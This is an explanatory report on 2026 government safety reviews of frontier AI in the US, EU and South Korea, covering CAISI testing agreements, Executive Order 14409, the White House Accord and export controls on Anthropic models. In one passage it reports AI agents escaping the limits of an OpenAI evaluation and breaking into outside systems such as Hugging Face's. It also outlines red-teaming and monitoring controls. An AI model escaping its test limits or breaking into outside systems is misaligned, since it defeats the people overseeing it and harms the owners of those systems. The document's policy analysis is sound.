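# Government safety reviews of advanced AI in the United States, the European Union and South Korea

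## What a government safety review of AI is

In a government safety review of AI, a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, examines whether an AI model or system is dangerous or poorly safeguarded. In 2026 the United States, the European Union and South Korea were reviewing the most capable AI models. The United States tested models that developers agreed to hand over, an approach that President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 widened in June. The European Union supervised developers under a binding law, the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January, left developers to assess their own systems and report to the government.

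A model is the trained program itself. A system is the product that someone builds around it, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The AI Act's list of definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. By that definition, a remote chance of catastrophe can be a greater risk than a common nuisance. Reviews of the most capable models mostly look for possible catastrophes, such as a model helping someone carry out a major cyberattack.

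The main tool of a review is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Reviewers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to get it to comply with requests it is meant to refuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation from verification in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used. A thorough review does both. A government that receives only a developer's written account can check its reasoning but cannot repeat the tests.

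### Tests, audits, standards and licences

Developers still do most testing of AI models themselves. Kumari described the usual methods in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Staff feed a model harmful requests to see whether it refuses, and specialists try to get round its safeguards with role-play and repeated questioning, a practice called red-teaming. A government may run exactly the same tests, but the two kinds of testing differ in who chooses the tests and who sees the results. Developers know their models best, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, they also judge whether a model is too risky to release while racing to release it, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early.

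In a private audit, an outsider examines the developer, usually on terms the developer sets. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a developer's models, security and decision-making with deep access to confidential information, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed for the job. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluators, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, notes that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Governments can also use private evaluators. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out when the state should run evaluations and when it should leave them to private firms. A review by a private evaluator is still a government review if an authority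 hires the evaluator, sets the questions and receives the findings.

A technical standard is a written specification for how to measure, document or secure something. It doesn't examine anything itself, but a law can depend on it. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone some of the AI Act's deadlines because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*).

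Under a licensing system, a developer cannot lawfully release a product without the government's prior permission, as with new medicines in the United States. None of the three systems works this way, though the idea has had serious backers. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, and in spring 2026 some U.S. officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* recounts. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), withholds authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A country without licensing may still have the power to pull a model from the market after release, but it can't make the developer wait for approval beforehand.

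### Where the reviews came from

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes 2023 as the high point of official worry about AI safety. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, small public bodies whose technical staff test models and develop test methods. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments including the United States and South Korea agreed to link such institutes in a network. South Korea opened its own institute that November, and the European Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, the same year. Meanwhile, the U.S. institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after their release, according to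 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of that year's agreements and reports call it CAISI.

Two events in 2026 added to these bodies' work. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software security flaws at a pace that alarmed national security officials, and restricted it to a limited group of organisations. The White House, which had resisted AI regulation for more than a year, began to consider compulsory testing before release. In May, Jordamøn saw Washington moving toward such a requirement, but the order Trump signed in June created a voluntary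 framework. In July, it emerged that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of an internal OpenAI evaluation and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites the episode as a reason for stronger safety measures. Mythos had raised worries about what people might do with a model after its release, but the break-in happened during a developer's own testing, so a review timed to a model's launch could have missed the danger.

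### Which models, and which uses

Reviews of this kind focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other firms can build into their own products. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category as newer models improve.

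A law needs a more precise definition than that. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses several possible bases for a legal definition, including technical inputs, measured capabilities and the setting in which people use the model. Of the technical inputs, lawmakers have favoured training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

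The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A leading AI chip of 2023 had a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one such chip would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need a little under twelve days. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and would take the same ten thousand chips about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

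Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because it is more closely tied to risk. The three governments use different criteria. In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the developer can contest this presumption with evidence of the model's capabilities. South Korea combines its compute threshold with further criteria. The United States does not use compute for this purpose, and instead assesses a model's ability in cyber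 operations against a threshold that officials set through a classified process. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore fall under the European presumption but below the Korean threshold, and its status in the United States would depend on testing.

Governments also regulate AI by what people use it for. A reviewer of a hiring tool checks whether it ranks applicants fairly, and a reviewer of a diagnostic tool checks how often it misses a disease in a hospital's actual patients. Reviewing a frontier model is more open-ended, because nobody can list the model's users in advance. In the legal database AGORA's summary, the EU's AI Act covers both single-purpose systems in risky contexts and highly capable general-purpose systems. South Korea's act likewise has one set of duties for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors and another for frontier models, according to Digital Watch's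 *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. In May 2026, EU negotiators postponed the deadlines for high-risk uses but kept the framework for the most powerful models.

Passing one kind of review is little evidence that a model would pass the other. A model with sound safeguards against misuse may still be very bad at ranking job applicants, and one that has worked reliably in a hospital for years may still be able to write malicious software. But the two are connected. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on another developer's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

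### Three kinds of law

A U.S. executive order is a written instruction from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only where the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to issue it. Orders are usually directed at the government, and a House committee observed in 1957 that they "usually affect private individuals only indirectly" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation*). Executive Order 14409, for example, instructs agencies to design a testing framework that developers may join, and a developer that stays out does not violate the order. Orders are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

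An EU regulation has much more legal force. EUR-Lex's *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's official legal database, describes a law that binds everyone to whom it applies, in every member state at once, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. (An EU directive, by contrast, sets a goal that each state writes into its own law.) The AI Act is a regulation, so it places duties directly on companies. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it reads the Act. These are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from the guidelines is relying on a court to reject the Commission's reading.

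In South Korea, the National Assembly passes an act that sets out duties, and the president issues an enforcement decree that fills in the details. Both bind companies. The 10^26 FLOP threshold for AI is in the decree, so the government can change it without a new vote in the Assembly, provided it stays within the act.

### What to ask of each system

Four questions bring out how the systems differ in practice:

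- What law does the review rest on?
- What triggers it?
- What may the reviewer demand?
- What follows a bad result?

A review's legal basis determines how durable it is and whether a developer can refuse it. A review might be triggered by a compute total, a test score, a planned release or an accident, and its timing matters as much as its scope. Brundage and colleagues warn that a one-time assessment, such as one done just before release, can soon go out of date as the developer updates the model or connects it to new tools. Reviewers may ask for only a written summary or ordinary use of the model, or they may ask for access to its internal workings, training records and interviews with staff. A reviewer who sees only the public product may never learn what the model does with its safeguards switched off.

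A safety review is binding if the government can lawfully order, fine or stop a developer that refuses to comply. A bad result can also have consequences that no law prescribes. For example, the U.S. government sets minimum safety standards for cars, and a manufacturer may not sell a new car that fails them. The government also crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. A car with a poor rating is still legal to sell, but manufacturers design for the ratings because buyers can see them.

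Like a star rating, a safety review of AI can put pressure on a developer without being binding. A government can decline to buy a model, insurers can refuse to cover it, and a developer that ignored a warning may have to explain itself in court. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British institute and CAISI found in voluntary testing before release and that developers then fixed. Those developers had chosen to cooperate, so this is weak evidence about what a reluctant one would do. Even binding law can put little pressure on developers at first. South Korea's duties are compulsory, but the authorities promised at least a year of guidance and consultation before enforcement.

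Safety reviews that work like star ratings create pressure only if people see the results. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why it had stopped.

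## United States: federal testing by voluntary agreement

The U.S. government tests frontier models that their developers choose to hand over. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and has no regulatory powers. CAISI can't require companies to hand over models, so it negotiates with them one at a time. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second route for testing models with strong hacking abilities, under the Treasury and the security agencies. Almost four months later, six companies promised the White House that they would also bring in outside auditors, who would report to the companies' own boards.

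### CAISI's agreements

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when the centre was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. These were memoranda of understanding, statements of what each side intends to do, which courts rarely enforce. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The announcements give some idea of those priorities, since the institute described its subject in 2024 as AI safety research, testing and evaluation, and NIST was calling it national security testing by 2026.

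Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones let CAISI examine models again after release, when users may have found unforeseen ways around the safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, reports that the May agreements also provide for research on AI capabilities and security, and that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

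Those unprotected versions are probably the most valuable thing CAISI gets. Suppose it gives 50 hacking tasks to the public version of a model, which completes two because it refuses most of the others. The unprotected version completes 30. The first result shows what an ordinary user could do with the model, and the second shows what someone could do after stealing it or bypassing its refusals. A reviewer with only the first result might mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one. Still, the developer decides whether to supply the unprotected version.

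CAISI signs the agreements, but other agencies help with the testing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he told it to develop and conduct evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department, for example, runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it can judge whether a model's answer about these weapons is accurate enough to be dangerous. Lutnick put CAISI in charge of only the unclassified evaluations, leaving classified ones to others.

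The centre's latest name follows an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the order is not retroactive and does not change existing contracts. The new wording therefore gives developers no reason to reopen their agreements.

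In July the Congressional Research Service noted two weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not include every frontier developer. The May agreements added developers, but Meta was not among the five companies that had signed by then. CAISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, because their developers publish them for anyone to download. If a company neither publishes its model this way nor signs an agreement, CAISI can do little more with the model than an ordinary customer could.

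### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Most of the order concerns other matters, such as defending government networks and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, which covers the review, gave three lead agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set it up. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the head of NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI or its agreements, so a developer such as OpenAI could take part in both arrangements, one or neither.

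Subsection (a) calls for a classified process to benchmark the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets testers compare models. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the tasks and the threshold to the agencies. It also directs them to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model did.

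The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The phrase "such a determination" follows a reference to the threshold, so on a strict reading the director's job is to set the threshold. But under subsection (b) developers can ask the government whether a particular model meets it, and the NSA is the obvious agency to answer.

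Designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. It makes the model eligible for the rest of the scheme and marks it as one the government would like defenders to have. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also help the bank fix them. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

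The NSA, which judges how dangerous these models are, may also want to use them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order directs the government to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA's dual role isn't necessarily a flaw, since people who break into networks are good judges of hacking tools. But a developer might reasonably wonder whether its cooperation serves the safety review or the NSA's own use of the model.

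#### When the thirty days begin

Subsection (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model "under development" qualifies as covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days.

The order counts those 30 days of government access back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which are outside organisations, such as infrastructure operators, that receive the model early. Many reports instead counted back from public release, including *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

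Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a group of security companies on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 September. If the press accounts were right, access would begin on 1 November, a month after the security companies started using the model.

Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos to a limited group of organisations. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government could have waited indefinitely for a release that might never come, while dozens of people outside the company were already using the model. Counting back from the release to partners gives the government access before the partners have it.

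Under this wording, however, a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model to everyone on the same day has no partner release to count from. Developers of open-weight models often release this way. The order doesn't address such cases, though the framework may.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government only three days and still comply with the order. When the period ends, the order requires nothing further of either side, so the agencies need not produce a finding, and the developer need not wait for one or act on it.

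#### Partners, licensing and money

The framework also lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use a new model to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals have a model as good. However, the order has no criteria for choosing partners, and a security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals gains a commercial advantage with the government's help.

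Subsection (c) only prevents officials from using section 3 to require a licence or any other prior approval. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. In June, the administration used an export-control letter to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. It promises that access will be subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order alone and would need a separate nondisclosure agreement or another law. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participants to face more probing questions about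 their models' design, training data and red-teaming results, though they may get closer cooperation with the defence and civilian agencies.

The order provides no new money and depends on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

### The ninety-day draft

Trump had shelved an earlier version of the order in May. According to WIRED, senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved a revised text on the night of 1 June, and his aides drafted the final language the next morning. He signed the order that day.

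*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and the signed order reduced this to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the shorter period as "the AI industry's latest victory".

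The earlier proposal was probably not compulsory, although WIRED wrote that it "would have required" companies to provide access. Semafor describes a voluntary review whose timeline shrank, and BGR's short list would surely have included a change from compulsory to voluntary.

In 90 days, testers could find a weakness, wait for the developer to fix it and then test the model again, but in 30 days they may only have time to find it. The Congressional Research Service lists a review that is too short among the ways the scheme could miss risks, along with refusals by major developers and narrow criteria for covered models.

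But a voluntary review has to be short enough for developers to accept. For a company that releases a major model every four months, a 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the time between releases, while competitors released their own models. If the draft had survived, some developers might have offered the full 90 days and others might have stayed out. A 30-day review that most of the leading companies join could well catch more problems than a 90-day review that half of them avoid. Nobody can check whether this trade-off worked without knowing which companies have joined, how long they give the government and what the testers find.

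### The unpublished framework

The agencies finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is one of the two groups that head the list of signatories. The signatories differ widely in their politics and include Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, and the liberal Center for American Progress.

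There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. If the government published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would no longer be a reliable measure of the model's abilities. Publication could also show foreign hackers which attacks American officials most fear, and perhaps which ones they had not thought of. Companies are also less likely to hand over an unreleased model if details of it may become public.

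These reasons for secrecy apply to the content of the tests and to what developers reveal, but they are much weaker for the rules of the process, such as who may take part, how officials count the 30 days, who chooses the trusted partners and which agencies see the results. The coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but it wants the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. That division seems right. The government already publishes its crash-test procedures for cars, so carmakers know in advance how it will treat them.

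The signatories also argue that if only the largest companies see the framework, smaller labs and open-source developers have to guess what the government expects, while their biggest rivals help to shape it. They worry that this could entrench the large companies' models and let those companies influence the officials who review them. Open-weight developers have a particular reason for concern because the order's 30-day clause is such a poor fit for how they release models.

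The coalition's letter also warns that the government's early access gives it the power to deny or restrict access for the general public. The order grants no such power, and subsection (c) rules out compulsory preclearance. A framework could still ask participants to agree to a delay if testers find something alarming, and a company might find that hard to refuse. Publishing this framework would show whether it does so.

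The coalition also argues that members of Congress, who were considering laws on frontier AI in 2026, should be able to read the administration's rules before writing their own.

### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page document at the White House. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

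Crowell & Moring describes four layers of checks that each company promised to adopt. First, controls monitor for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during a model's training and use, and stop the model from hacking into systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes them if they don't. An independent external auditor also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

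The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own directors. No official sets the questions or has a right to the answers. These are private audits, which the government has encouraged, rather than government reviews. Trump acknowledged this when he told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

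Private audits can still be useful, because an auditor who spends several months inside a company may learn far more than a government team that has a model for 30 days. Much depends on the standard the auditor applies, and the companies will have a large part in writing it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Crowell & Moring warns that competitors that meet to agree on common rules risk violating antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

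#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

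The post gives the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It also puts the Force in charge of the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It contains nothing about testing models or punishing companies. Crowell & Moring, citing press reports, says the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027.

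Its leaders have sounded more ambitious than the post. Kupor told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That would make the Accord's audits much more like a government review. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because financial regulators can also fine a bank that ignores the result.

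#### What happens on 31 December

Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

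The companies' third promise for the December deadline is to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. According to the part of the statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the controls are to focus on critical areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

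These commitments are modest. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and CNA's report gives no date for a finished audit. The companies have to announce the roadmap publicly but not the hiring of an auditor, so an outsider may have trouble telling on 1 January whether every company has hired one.

Neither the Accord nor Trump's post makes it unlawful to miss the deadline. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. After the December meeting, Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the Accord "nonbinding",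 although it thought the meeting added heft.

The pressure to comply is political. Six of the best-known companies in the country have given the president a date, and he can embarrass any that misses it. Ferguson's job at the FTC may also make them careful. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against one that publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did. But the FTC already had this power and would have to use it in the ordinary way, and the Force has no special authority over it.

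The other possibility is to turn the steps into laws and regulations, which the Accord says may make sense "over time". Kupor has also mentioned existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility, but such law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and it gives nobody the power to require an auditor by December 31.

### Risks other than hacking

Under Executive Order 14409, only cyber ability can make a model "covered". Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded ten days after the signing that the order was squarely about cybersecurity and national security, and that AI safety "isn't the centerpiece". A specialised model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was useless at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

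For general-purpose models the gap is probably smaller. Improvements that make a model better at programming and long chains of reasoning tend to make it better at biology too, so a model with worrying biological abilities is likely to have concerned the NSA already. Once a model is covered, the order does not limit the government to cyber testing, so officials could use some of the 30 days to ask about pathogens. The lead agencies are not the obvious choice for this work, but the order lets them coordinate with others "as appropriate", which could include the Energy Department's laboratories or the government's health researchers.

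CAISI's agreements almost certainly cover more than the order does. NIST's announcement in May described their subject as national security, and in 2025 Lutnick instructed CAISI to concentrate on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre's first tests of unreleased models, in late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, also covered biology. So the agreements allow CAISI to examine a model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, but it is unclear whether it has to, or whether it does so for every model. The agreements do not commit it to publishing the results, so a developer's customers can't tell whether a model passed a biology test or was never given one.

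The reviews are also poorly suited to risks that arise before release, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Subsection (b) lets a developer bring in the government while a model is still under development, but the developer has to initiate this. The Accord is more helpful, since its controls are supposed to operate during training and catch models that try to get into other systems. At that stage, though, the developer's own staff watch the model, and an auditor hired by the developer checks them.

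None of these arrangements deals with harm to ordinary users. A chatbot that gives a teenager harmful advice about an eating disorder may pose no threat to national security, and neither CAISI nor the NSA has been asked to look for such advice.

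## United States: what is legally binding

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model. Federal officials can still restrict a model under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did so under export-control law. Several states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory federal reviews, but none of their bills is law.

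### The export-control letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, after a report that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in writing that it now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either version.

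Export-control law lets the government require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that says which items need a licence for which destinations. To act faster, BIS can send a single company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular transactions, and the requirement applies at once. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

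If a Canadian engineer on a work visa studies controlled chip designs in a San Francisco office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the same idea. It applied to every country and to any foreign person "wherever located", until further notice, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. U.S. citizens and permanent residents did not count as foreign persons, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them.

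Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the letter gave it no time to build one. An account with an American address might belong to a French student in Boston. Many customers also reach the models through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the restriction could extend to any tool that passed a foreign employee's request to the models. Applying for licences would not have helped much, since a consumer product has far too many users for case-by-case approval. Anthropic switched off both models for all users worldwide that night and kept its other models running.

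#### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. Officials could vet the listed organisations, which operated and defended critical infrastructure, one by one, but they couldn't do that for the general public.

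Under Executive Order 14409, developers have a say in who the trusted partners are. But in this case the Commerce Department decided which organisations could have the model, and Anthropic still needed a licence to supply it to foreign users anywhere else.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day, after adding a new safeguard against the reported weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also claims that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them very strong. If that is right, the government's own testing centre did not regard the original safeguards as poor, which makes an emergency order harder to justify. But CAISI's findings are not public, and Anthropic has an interest in describing them favourably.

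Lutnick said the restrictions were withdrawn because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

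### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions behind the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that models with strong hacking abilities could pose such a risk, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide. The regulation applies more plausibly to a buyer with links to Russian intelligence than to a hospital in Denmark.

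It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

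The government could respond that access to a model can leak some of its abilities, because a foreign laboratory could send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the existing rules a poor parallel for this argument. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a chatbot one.

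Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer might itself be controlled if it explained how to build a cyberweapon. This theory fits the government's concern better, but the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers to ordinary requests such as help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible, although he wrote before the letter's text became public.

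The Commerce Department has used this power once and still has it, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

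On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether his department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access.

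At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and said that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. So one department could impose the restriction alone, but a company would have had to satisfy several to get a licence. Asked whether BIS had analysed the risk itself, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and named CAISI.

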